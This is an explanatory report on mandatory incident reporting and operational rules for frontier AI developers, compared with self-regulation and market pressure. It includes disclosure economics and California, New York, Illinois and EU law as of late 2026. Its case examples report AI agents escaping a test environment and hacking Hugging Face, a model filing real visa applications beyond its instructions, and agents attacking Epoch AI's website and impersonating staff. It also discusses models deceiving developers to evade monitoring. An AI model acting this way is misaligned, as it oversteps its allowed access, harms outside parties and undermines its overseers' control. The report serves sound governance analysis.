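# Mandatory incident reporting and operational rules for frontier AI developers, compared with self-regulation and market pressure

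## What are mandatory incident reporting and operational rules, and what are the alternatives?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated computing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. Arnold and Llerena (2026) pointed out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that US state AI laws arguably did not oblige OpenAI to report the incident. Mandatory incident reporting is a legal duty to tell a public authority about failures of this kind. Operational rules require a company to follow particular procedures day to day, such as isolating the systems on which it tests its models. Together they make up narrow operational regulation, which sets binding rules for how a developer runs its operations and reports failures, but does not require government approval of models or control their design. Supporters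 want such rules to supplement the existing restraints on AI companies, which are their own safety policies and pressure from customers, investors and insurers.

### The basic terms

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers have mostly defined the category by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act set it at 10²⁵, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Compute is only a proxy for danger, but a company can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model whose abilities could be measured. Some laws also consider the company's size. Under SB 53, the 2025 California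 law on safety frameworks and incident reports, a "large" frontier developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) defended regulating companies instead of individual models or uses, arguing that American law already does so in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly.

An incident is an event in which an AI system, or a failure in how a company secured or ran it, caused harm or crossed a boundary that its operator had set. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a mild one. Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026. The department processed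 none of them. The federal guidance *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) calls this type of event a control incident, in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator imposed.

Not every definition of an incident would include the visa forms. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that they differ on whether harm must have occurred. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the EU's AI Act both require actual harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public archive, also includes events that nearly caused it. The definition determines what a company must look for and what an authority will hear about.

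A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If an engineer had cut the model's connection after it reached the live visa form but before it submitted anything, that would have been a near miss. Older industries deliberately collect data on near misses. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites the international aviation rules, which require no-blame investigations of near misses, and the Basel II banking framework, which includes near-miss data in risk management. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

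An operational control is a procedure or technical measure in daily use, such as a monitor that tracks an agent's actions and can halt it. The federal guidance sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They include testing whether the monitors work, retaining evidence, and verifying containment before an agent resumes. A legislature could make any of them binding, which is roughly what proposals for operational rules would do.

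Self-regulation means rules that companies write, adopt and enforce themselves, alone or through an industry body. A recent example is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary document from the White House and some of the leading AI companies. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called it in many ways a positive step. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the standard arguments for and against self-regulation in its textbook. Companies can change their own rules faster than a government can change a law, but competition can lead them to neglect safety, and they may lack reasons to weigh the effects on everyone else.

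Market discipline is pressure from customers, investors, lenders and insurers who respond to what they learn about a company's risks. One example is Volvo's success in selling safety to car buyers, which AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* presents as a model for AI. Volvo's history also shows that a market can act years before the law does, but with only partial results. The company introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, but Bommasani and colleagues note that the federal government required belts in all new cars only in 1968, after overcoming the industry's opposition. The nearest proposal for AI is a mutual insurer, with the developers' own money at stake, that would enforce standards and review incidents (Dattani 2026, *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*).

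### Telling an authority and telling the public

People often use "disclosure" for both incident reporting, which means telling a public authority, possibly in confidence, and public disclosure, which means telling everyone, including competitors and investors. The federal guidance lists these as separate practices, "Notify Government" and "Share Information Publicly", and lists coordination with affected parties as another.

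A confidential report can contain details that would be dangerous or commercially costly to publish, such as an unrepaired software flaw, but its value depends entirely on the recipient. An authority with staff and powers can investigate, warn other developers or change a rule. Arnold and Llerena warn that if the report stays inside a state agency with limited authority, society pays for the reporting and gets little of the benefit. Publication can work without a capable agency because customers can leave, insurers can raise their prices, rival developers can check for the same weakness, and outside researchers can scrutinize the account, as many did after the Hugging Face breach. But a company that expects these reactions has a motive to publish as little as it can.

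Bommasani and colleagues generally favour publication, because journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to identify harms from technology. They accept confidentiality for incident reports, and suggest that agencies might pass anonymised findings on to other developers. Confidential reports cannot support market discipline, because investors and customers cannot respond to a failure that only a regulator knows about.

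*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) breaks a reporting duty into four elements: the body that receives the report, the event that triggers it, the time allowed, and the consequence of not reporting. The EU's AI Act specifies the first three by requiring providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). Such duties are still uncommon elsewhere. Of the 105 entries on serious incident reporting in the twenty-jurisdiction study, 27 recorded some form of duty, either imposed or recommended, and 78 recorded a confirmed absence.

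### From no rules to licensing

Governments can ask much less or much more of a developer than this. The table orders the main options by how much they constrain the developer.

| Approach | What the company must do before a failure | What it must do after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| No AI-specific rules | Obey the general law | Answer for harm under ordinary liability law |
| Voluntary promises | Nothing binding beyond the general law | Nothing further; it chooses whether to report or publish |
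| Reporting duty | Be able to recognise a reportable event | Tell the authority, within a deadline |
| Required controls | Run specified measures, such as isolation, logging and monitoring | Carry out any specified response, such as halting the agent and keeping the evidence |
| General duty of care | Take reasonable care to prevent harm, by means of its own choosing | Defend that care before a court or regulator |
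| Licensing | Obtain approval before going ahead | Face new conditions, suspension or loss of the licence |

Narrow operational regulation covers the reporting duty and the required controls. Real statutes can fit more than one row. SB 53 is mainly a reporting and transparency law, yet AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) notes that large developers must implement their safety frameworks as well as publish them, which makes a voluntary promise more like a duty. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone further on controls by requiring safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly, as Moses (2026) recounts in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. California has since moved back toward such controls. In September 2026 Newsom ordered recommendations on mandatory independent verification, shutdown mechanisms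 and wider incident reporting, and in November the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards.

Required controls and a duty of care differ in who decides which safety measures a company takes. With required controls, the legislature or an agency specifies the measures, so a company knows in advance whether it complies, but the measures may be obsolete in two years. With a duty of care, the company chooses its own measures and may not find out that they were inadequate until a judge rules on them. By 2025, Colorado had enacted a duty of care that covered automated decisions about people rather than frontier models in particular.

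Licensing requires developers to demonstrate safety before anything has gone wrong. US agencies regulate pesticides this way: they evaluate toxicity studies, can grant conditional registrations, and re-evaluate products as the science changes. One proposal for AI stops just short of licensing. It would require a federal evaluation of each frontier model before release, but the evaluator could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the deadline passed. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that such a requirement constrains developers only to the extent that the agency has enough staff to keep pace.

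A few proposals do not fit on the spectrum between mandatory rules and self-regulation. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments set the priorities and leave market forces and industry research to work out the technical methods of regulation.

### The evidence dilemma and "trust but verify"

Much of the case for starting with reports comes from the California Report. Newsom asked for it in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, and Bommasani and colleagues published it in June 2025. The report offered a way to make policy while experts disagree about the size of the danger, but endorsed no particular bill. Some experts expected large-scale harm within months, while others thought it was decades away.

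Their reasoning starts from the fact that companies know a good deal about their models that governments do not. In a 2024 index, 14 leading developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about what their models do once in use. Bommasani and colleagues point to the tobacco and oil industries, where companies had research on the harm their products did that the public lacked, though without attributing the same motives to AI developers.

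Adverse event reporting is meant to close part of the gap. The term comes from medicine, where doctors and manufacturers report unexpected reactions to a vaccine or drug. A regulator defines a class of bad outcomes, such as injury or property damage, and learns the causes from the reports, so it doesn't have to list every hazard in advance. The idea can appeal to people who disagree about AI risk, because companies will file few reports at low cost if serious events are rare, and the government will find out sooner if they are common. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow definition of an adverse event, which agencies can widen as they learn, and combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users.

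They also concede weaknesses. Compliance can be poor even where reporting is compulsory, as with vaccine reactions. Somebody also has to read the reports, and the US scheme for cyber incidents is estimated to cost billions of dollars to run over ten years. Two other problems have become clearer since. First, a legislature has to define which events must be reported, so it still has to take some view of what is dangerous. Second, the California Report treated adverse event reporting as a way to monitor models after release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, one of them on a model that OpenAI had not released. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, therefore recommends that reporting duties cover near misses and events during training, evaluation and internal use.

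The California Report took the phrase "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific review of AI safety. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) apply it to lawmaking in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. Legislators who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, but harm may occur while they wait for proof. The researchers argue that SB 53 eases the dilemma by producing evidence that later policy can use.

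The law takes a "trust but verify" approach. It relies on developers, which have most of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and it gives government bodies the power to check their claims. Incident reports help with this checking because they can show that a safeguard described in a company's framework failed. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

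So far the arrangement relies more on trust than on verification. Moses notes that developers write most of the disclosures themselves and that no California law requires them to be audited. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that the state must strengthen independent assessment and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Some of the idea's originators also worked on their report, so it is more a development of the idea than an outside test. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both documents, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the first and contributed to the second, has since joined Anthropic.

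### What to compare

Reporting laws, self-regulation and market pressure can be compared by who learns of a failure, how soon they learn of it, and what changes as a result. The last is the hardest to determine and the most important, because even a prompt report prevents nothing unless someone acts differently because of it.

In October 2026, the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task, and the agents went looking for answers on the live website of the research group Epoch AI, where they attempted a database attack and impersonated staff. No law applied, but both organisations published accounts the following month, according to *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026). Epoch also proposed three voluntary minimum standards for the evaluation industry. Neely, who thinks markets build the safety record first and regulators codify it later, attributes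 their openness to each side's certainty that the other would publish. That certainty requires an outside party who has noticed something, and when a failure stays inside the company, the developer may be the only one who knows.

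## Why would a company keep its own failures quiet?

An AI developer that discovers a serious failure can report it, publish it or say nothing. Economists have studied such choices since the late 1970s, mostly in markets for ordinary goods. An early result was that companies should disclose what they know without a law requiring it, because people would take silence as a sign of bad news. Later work has largely explained why companies stay silent anyway, and several of the explanations fit AI incidents well.

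### Why silence should defeat itself

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a merchant who sells closed boxes of apples. A box holds anything from zero to 100 apples, and only the merchant knows how many. The law forbids false labels but does not require a label. If the merchant leaves a box blank, buyers assume it is empty, because anyone with even three apples would have gained by writing "at least three". Buyers likewise take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a merchant with seven would have written seven. The merchant can therefore do no better than print the true number.

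When there are many sellers, the best one discloses first to avoid getting the same price as everyone else. The second-best seller is then the best of those still silent and has the same motive, and so on until only the worst is silent. Economists call this process unravelling. Grossman showed that the conclusion also holds for a monopolist who will never see the buyer again, a case he chose because it most favours concealment. He extended the result to qualities that a seller cannot easily prove, such as a car's reliability. The seller can then offer a warranty against breakdown instead of a label, and buyers treat anything less than a full warranty as a bad sign.

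*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result with a game between a salesman and a buyer, and suggests that such games could also describe a regulated company and its regulator. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is bad, so the salesman reveals everything. If markets worked like this, a law against lying would be enough, and compulsory disclosure would add costs but no information.

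The theory that sellers will disclose their quality voluntarily depends on assumptions that often don't hold. *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the field by Dranove and Jin (2010), lists eight, including that sellers know their own quality, that disclosure costs nothing, and that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. Restaurants, for example, have not usually displayed their hygiene reports until regulators made them.

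In a laboratory experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), players with private information decided whether to reveal it to other players. They revealed good news and withheld bad news, and without repeated feedback, many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence. Customers of AI companies get little such feedback because they seldom learn afterwards what a company left out.

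### When nobody knows there is anything to disclose

Buyers know that every box contains some number of apples, but they do not know whether an AI developer has had an incident this month. Milgrom recognised that his result depended on buyers knowing whether the seller has something to disclose. In his model, the buyer could verify each fact about the product and also the statement "I have reported everything I know". He did not explore the case in which the buyer cannot verify that statement.

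Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt the company's future earnings. As *Certification Design with Common Values* summarises his answer, if some sellers have no information, those with bad information can pass for them. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2016), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, describe a simple case in which a seller tests a product and the test is occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces a good result and says nothing about a bad one. When the seller is silent, buyers cannot tell whether the result was bad or inconclusive, so they pay slightly more than a bad product is worth.

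Some invented prices show how stable this silence is. Suppose one of ten developers has had a serious incident, and customers would pay $100 for access to a model from a developer with no serious incidents but only $60 if they knew of one. If all ten stay silent, customers pay the average, $96. The developer with the incident would lose $36 a sale by disclosing it. The other nine lose $4 a sale and can do little about it, because a company can prove that an incident happened but can hardly prove that none did. Unravelling never starts because the best companies have no credible way to set themselves apart. A warranty would not help either, because it pays out only on a breakdown that the buyer can observe.

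The customers in this example pay the right price on average, but they cannot choose the safer companies, so the market gives no company a reason to become safer.

Outsiders may not need to know very much to get a company to disclose more. In Dye's later model, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, investors sometimes find out whether a company has received information, and the company withholds less when they are more likely to find out. Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI were in a similar position after the attack on Epoch's website, since each knew that the other could publish.

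A company may also publish some facts while withholding others that matter. In a variant of Milgrom's game, the buyer can take in only a few facts, and the salesman presents the most favourable ones. The buyer rightly infers that the rest are no better, but never learns what they are. Dranove and Jin note in their review that a company with a good record may also hold back because, if it publishes its figures this year, it may have to publish them next year, when they could be worse.

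### Harm to strangers and lessons for rivals

Even if unravelling were complete and companies disclosed every failure, buyers would respond only to the failures they care about. A business that pays for OpenAI's models could reasonably regard the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as someone else's problem and keep buying, even if it knew all about the incident. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on people outside the transaction.

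Much of the benefit of an incident report goes to outsiders, including competitors, who can learn from the failure. The company that wrote the report bears the embarrassment and the legal risk. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, offered a theory of why managers disclose selectively when some of what they know is proprietary, meaning that its release could change the company's earnings. Details of a security failure are often proprietary in this sense.

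Rivals may not disclose information voluntarily even when they would all gain from doing so. Darrough (1993) modelled two competitors deciding in advance whether to share private information. When they compete on quantity and the information concerns demand, neither commits to disclosure, although both companies and their customers might be better off if a regulator enforced it. The model deals with market demand rather than safety failures, so it shows only that this kind of outcome is possible.

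An entire industry can also have an interest in silence. Dranove and Jin explain that makers of less harmful cigarettes didn't advertise the fact because disclosing the long-term harm would have reduced demand for every brand. A developer with unusually good containment has a similar reason not to advertise it if doing so would lead customers to ask whether they should use AI agents at all.

### Where lawsuits fall short

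Liability is the traditional answer to an externality. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes has reason to take care, without a regulator telling it how. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compared liability with safety regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm in full, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

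Liability usually makes better use of knowledge than regulation does, because a company understands its own operations better than an official does. It is often cheaper to run too, since courts need to act only after someone has suffered harm. The case for regulation rests on two weaknesses of liability. First, a company cannot lose more than it owns, so one with $5 billion in assets that might cause $50 billion of harm can lose at most a tenth of that amount. It also has little reason to insure itself in full, because part of the premium would cover damage it could never have paid for. Second, a company can escape liability altogether if the victims do not know who harmed them.

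Shavell argues that liability suits ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health and the environment call for direct regulation. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) formalizes the argument and finds that using both is generally better, because neither alone produces the right level of care. Regulators lack information, and those who cause harm may escape suit or be unable to pay, which weakens liability.

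The largest AI developers can pay for most accidents, so inability to pay weakens liability mainly in a catastrophe. Companies can also avoid being sued, which weakens liability for smaller harms as well, and concealment makes this more likely. A victim who learns of an incident through a report can sue, but that prospect gives the company another reason to hide the incident. Liability and reporting therefore support each other only if hiding incidents has serious consequences for the company.

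Reporting duties also give regulators information they lack, unlike rules on how to design a model. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues favoured adverse event reporting for this reason in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, but warned against rushing into heavier regulation. They were cautious about disclosure duties in general, because some require information that nobody can yet collect and others depend on agencies having the expertise to check what they receive. Rishi Bommasani and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-wrote both this essay and the later California Report, so the two documents are not independent support for the idea.

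### Rewarding companies that come forward

Many laws treat people more leniently if they report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how lenient the law should be. Let *r* be the penalty for someone who reports, *s* the penalty for someone whom the authority catches, and *p* the chance of being caught. A person who cares only about the expected cost reports when

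*r* ≤ *p* × *s*.

If the authority catches one offender in five and fines each of them $100 million, it can offer a $20 million fine to offenders who report themselves, and all of them will report. Deterrence stays the same, because breaking the law still costs $20 million on average. The authority saves money because it doesn't have to investigate people who have confessed, and cautious offenders avoid the risk of the larger fine. An early report can also limit the damage, as with a toxic spill.

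The penalty discount for self-reporting should be large when investigators have little evidence and small when they already have a lot. Kaplow and Shavell thought the discounts on offer were often too small, given how unlikely detection was. They also noted that some offenders stay silent because they do not know they have broken a rule. For example, a firm may be unaware that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance.

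An AI developer that reports a failure stands to lose more than an official fine. The authority can waive the fine, but it cannot stop customers from leaving if the news gets out. The condition still applies if *r* and *s* stand for everything the company loses, but the authority then controls only part of each.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer discovers one of its agents has broken out of a test. Reporting the incident would cost the developer $20 million in staff time, legal claims and lost contracts. Hiding it carries a 20% chance of exposure, which would cost $60 million, so the expected cost of hiding is $12 million. The developer therefore hides the incident, even though a report would have saved other people $50 million.

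| Rule | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | $20m | 20% × $60m = $12m | Hide |
| $1m fine for hiding | $20m | 20% × $61m = $12.2m | Hide |
| $50m fine for hiding | $20m | 20% × $110m = $22m | Report |
| $1m fine, 40% chance of exposure | $20m | 40% × $61m = $24.4m | Report |
| $1m fine, safe harbour | $10m | 20% × $61m = $12.2m | Report |

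California's law caps the fine at $1 million, which barely changes the calculation because the company pays it only if someone exposes the incident. The fine would have to exceed $40 million to make reporting cheaper than staying quiet. Reporting would also be cheaper with a $1 million fine if the chance of exposure were above about 33%, or if a safe harbour (a legal promise of lighter treatment) cut the cost of reporting to $10 million.

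Moderate changes can together make reporting cheaper than hiding a failure. With a $10 million fine, a 25% chance of exposure and a safe harbour that reduces the cost of reporting to $15 million, hiding has an expected cost of $17.5 million, so the company reports.

These remedies affect the company's effort to prevent incidents differently. Under the larger fine or the better detection, each incident costs the company $20 million, compared with $12 million when there was no duty. Under the safe harbour, it costs only $10 million, so the company has slightly less reason to prevent the next one. Kaplow and Shavell's method avoids this by making the discount no larger than necessary. If the safe harbour cut the cost of reporting to $12 million, the company would still report and would have the same incentive to prevent incidents as it had with no duty.

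In the same example, a duty to report would be a mistake if the report saved others $5 million instead of $50 million. Reporting would cost the company $8 million more than hiding the failure, which exceeds the $5 million benefit to others. Dranove and Jin cite a 1982 model by Boyan Jovanovic in which compulsory disclosure is excessive when the cost of disclosing is the only reason for silence. A legislature cannot determine from the theory which failures companies should have to report.

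### The incentive not to look

If the duty covers only incidents that a company discovers, a developer that does not monitor its agents will have little to report. Outsiders may still expose the failure, with the same 20% chance of a $60 million loss, so the expected cost of not monitoring is $12 million. Finding and reporting the incident costs $20 million, plus the cost of monitoring.

A larger fine for hiding failures would not give the developer a reason to look for them. If the fine were $50 million, a developer that looked would report what it found and pay $20 million, but not looking would still cost it only $12 million. Dranove and Jin give an example of the same problem in medicine, where a drug company runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to disclose all the findings.

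Companies do have their own reasons to look for faults. A developer that finds one early can repair it before it causes a worse failure. If early discovery saved this company more than the combined total of $8 million and the cost of monitoring, it would look regardless of what the law required. The incentive not to look is therefore strongest for failures that are expensive to detect and mostly harm other people.

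Regulators may therefore need to require monitoring as well as reporting. Monitoring is the easier requirement to enforce, because an inspector can check on any day whether a company keeps and reviews logs, even if nothing has gone wrong. In the example, the expected penalty for not monitoring has to exceed $8 million, ignoring the cost of monitoring. A fine just above $8 million is enough if inspectors catch every company that does not monitor, but it has to exceed $16 million if they catch only half. The fine for hiding incidents must also stay above $40 million, or the company will monitor and then conceal what it finds. The $10 million safe harbour could produce both monitoring and reporting without a separate duty to monitor, if monitoring cost less than $2 million.

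### When markets or an industry body would be enough

None of this shows that every industry needs a reporting law. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, studied how reputations and brand names can keep companies honest when no outsider enforces their promises. According to Rasmusen's (1989) summary of their mechanism in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, sellers keep quality high to protect the profits they expect from continuing to charge more than it costs them to produce.

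Market pressure can control hidden failures only if customers eventually find out about them. The people harmed must also be able to take their business elsewhere, or must matter to those who can. Finally, the profit a company expects to lose by hiding a failure, given the chance that it is never caught, must be larger than what it saves by hiding it.

An industry body can work even if customers notice nothing, as long as its members gain enough from each other's reports and can detect and punish a member that stays silent. Dranove and Jin observe that trade associations use disclosure and credentials partly to stop members from benefiting from the industry's reputation without contributing to it.

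Large AI developers meet some of these conditions. There are only a few of them, they sell month after month to many of the same businesses, and they hope for enormous future profits. A scandal at one can damage the others, so each has reason to care how the rest behave.

Suppose, extending the earlier example, that five developers each have one such incident a year, and that $20 million of the $50 million benefit from each report goes to the other four, or $5 million apiece. If all five agree to report, each pays $8 million more than it would by hiding its incident and receives lessons worth $20 million from the others, a net gain of $12 million a year. A developer that breaks the agreement saves $8 million but runs a 20% risk of being exposed and expelled. Its expected loss is $2.4 million for each further year the agreement would have lasted, so hiding an incident stops being profitable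 once the developers expect at least four more years of cooperation. Fifty small companies that rarely dealt with each other would find such an agreement much harder to sustain.

The remaining $30 million of benefit from each report goes to people outside the group, so the members have no commercial reason to consider it. The five companies can also agree to share their incidents only with each other.

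## What must developers report under the rules of late 2026?

A reporting law requires developers to report incidents to an outside recipient. When developers share incidents only with each other, the public doesn't learn about them. Three US states have passed such laws for frontier developers, but only California's was in force at the start of December 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027. The European Union has its own reporting duty, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. The US federal government has demanded reports without passing a law.

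Most of these rules set deadlines of one to fifteen days. The definition of an incident matters more, because no deadline applies to a failure that falls outside it.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ operations, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff from the evaluation group METR. "Large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have extra duties. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. The law recognises four kinds:

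- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model.)
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A frontier model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

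"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

Most of the definition therefore depends on actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and no injury followed, SB 53 would not require a report. Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. That category arguably would not cover an agent that got out of a test through a software flaw without deceiving its developer. According to GovAI, California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the reporting threshold.

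The duty also covers only models above the compute threshold. The law encourages reports about smaller models but does not require them, so a developer that achieved the same abilities with less compute could legally choose not to report a failure.

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which could be the police instead of the Office of Emergency Services.

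The report can be very short. The statute's reporting section, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires the state's form to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The section does not require developers to report the cause or any repairs, or to submit logs. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

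The office must review every report from a developer and may review reports that members of the public submit through the same channel. It can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The section does not require it to investigate incidents or warn other developers. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders will see only an anonymised annual summary, which the office must produce from January 2027.

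Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. They cover developers' internal work more than any other part of SB 53 does, because they include models the public has never used. But they describe what a company thinks might go wrong, and an incident can still occur after the company has assessed the risk as low.

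Fines depend on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. The same maximum applies when a large developer breaks its own safety framework. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a company with less revenue must still report but does not face this fine if it fails to.

Employees may do more than the fine to make companies report incidents. SB 53 protects staff who work on risk assessment from retaliation if they tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. California's general labour law protects any employee who reports a breach of SB 53. Both protections make it more likely that a hidden incident will be exposed. They help less when an incident falls outside SB 53's definition, because the company doesn't have to report it.

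SB 53 also lets developers follow a federal standard instead of its own reporting requirements. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose if its reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer that chooses the federal standard and fails to meet it breaks California law, so voluntary federal guidance could become binding on the companies that opt for it.

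### How New York and Illinois differ

*Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026), the relevant section of New York's RAISE Act, copies much of California's text, including the four-item report and the 24-hour rule. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The main change is the ordinary deadline, which falls from 15 days to 72 hours. New York also starts the period earlier, when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

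Suppose an engineer finds strong evidence of a reportable incident at 9 a.m. on a Monday, and an internal investigation confirms it ten days later. In New York, the report is due by 9 a.m. that Thursday. In California, the company could argue that it "discovered" the incident only when the investigation ended, which would give it until 25 days after the engineer's finding. A company that operates in both states will have to meet the earlier deadline, so California may start to receive faster reports without changing its law.

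New York gives its office somewhat more control than California does. A developer that wants to send its internal-risk summaries less often than every three months needs the office's agreement, while in California it only has to tell the state. Developers that follow a federal standard must still send New York copies of their federal reports. The office's annual summary, due from 2028, must include any changes to the law that the office recommends. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

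Illinois's SB 315 also sets a 72-hour deadline and uses essentially the same definition of an incident, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis. The two newer laws will therefore make reports quicker but will cover few events that California's law leaves out.

### The European Union's duty and the dispute over its scope

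Article 55(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report them to the AI Office along with possible corrective measures. This applies to companies that have used at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, to train a model available in the EU, unless the AI Office exempts them.

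The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition is wider than California's in some respects. It covers a single serious injury, whatever the model did to cause it, and serious damage far below $1 billion.

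Lawyers still disagree about whether it covers an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers. Fischer and Presta write that the attack on Hugging Face arguably produced none of the four results. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance does not bind the courts. A lawyer arguing that the attack is covered could reply that "indirectly" is a broad word, and that a breach exposing personal data may infringe the fundamental right to data protection in the EU's Charter.

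A second disagreement is whether the reporting duty covers models still in testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a developer could argue that an unreleased model that escapes from an internal test is not yet regulated. But the Commission's guidelines refer to requests for access "throughout the entire model lifecycle". The reporting article also applies to the provider of a *model*, while the definition of a serious incident refers to an AI *system*, which usually means a model built into a usable product. A court would have to decide how the two fit together.

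The EU's Code of Practice fills in many of the missing details. It is a document that developers can sign to show how they will comply with the Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all signed its chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, so it must demonstrate compliance in some other way. Kodama and Chen list the Code's deadlines for a first report:

| Type of incident | Deadline |
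|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Someone dies | 10 days |
| Serious damage to people's health or basic rights, to the environment or to property | 15 days |

The rules allow more time to report a death than a cyber breach. One possible reason is that a company can still limit the damage from stolen weights or a failing power grid if it acts quickly, while it may take longer to establish whether a model contributed to a death.

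The Code's five-day deadline also implies that a cybersecurity breach can be a serious incident, although the Act's definition does not list such breaches. A company that has signed the Code will find it awkward to argue that a breach cannot be a serious incident.

European reports must contain much more than American ones. Signatories have to describe the chain of events, analyse the root cause and state what they have done or recommend doing about it. They must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. They must keep the records for at least five years. If thieves copied a signatory's model weights and the company found out on 1 March, its first report would be due by 6 March. SB 53 would require the company to report the theft to California only if someone was physically harmed.

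The European rules leave the investigation of an incident to the company. GovAI points out that they do not require an independent inquiry.

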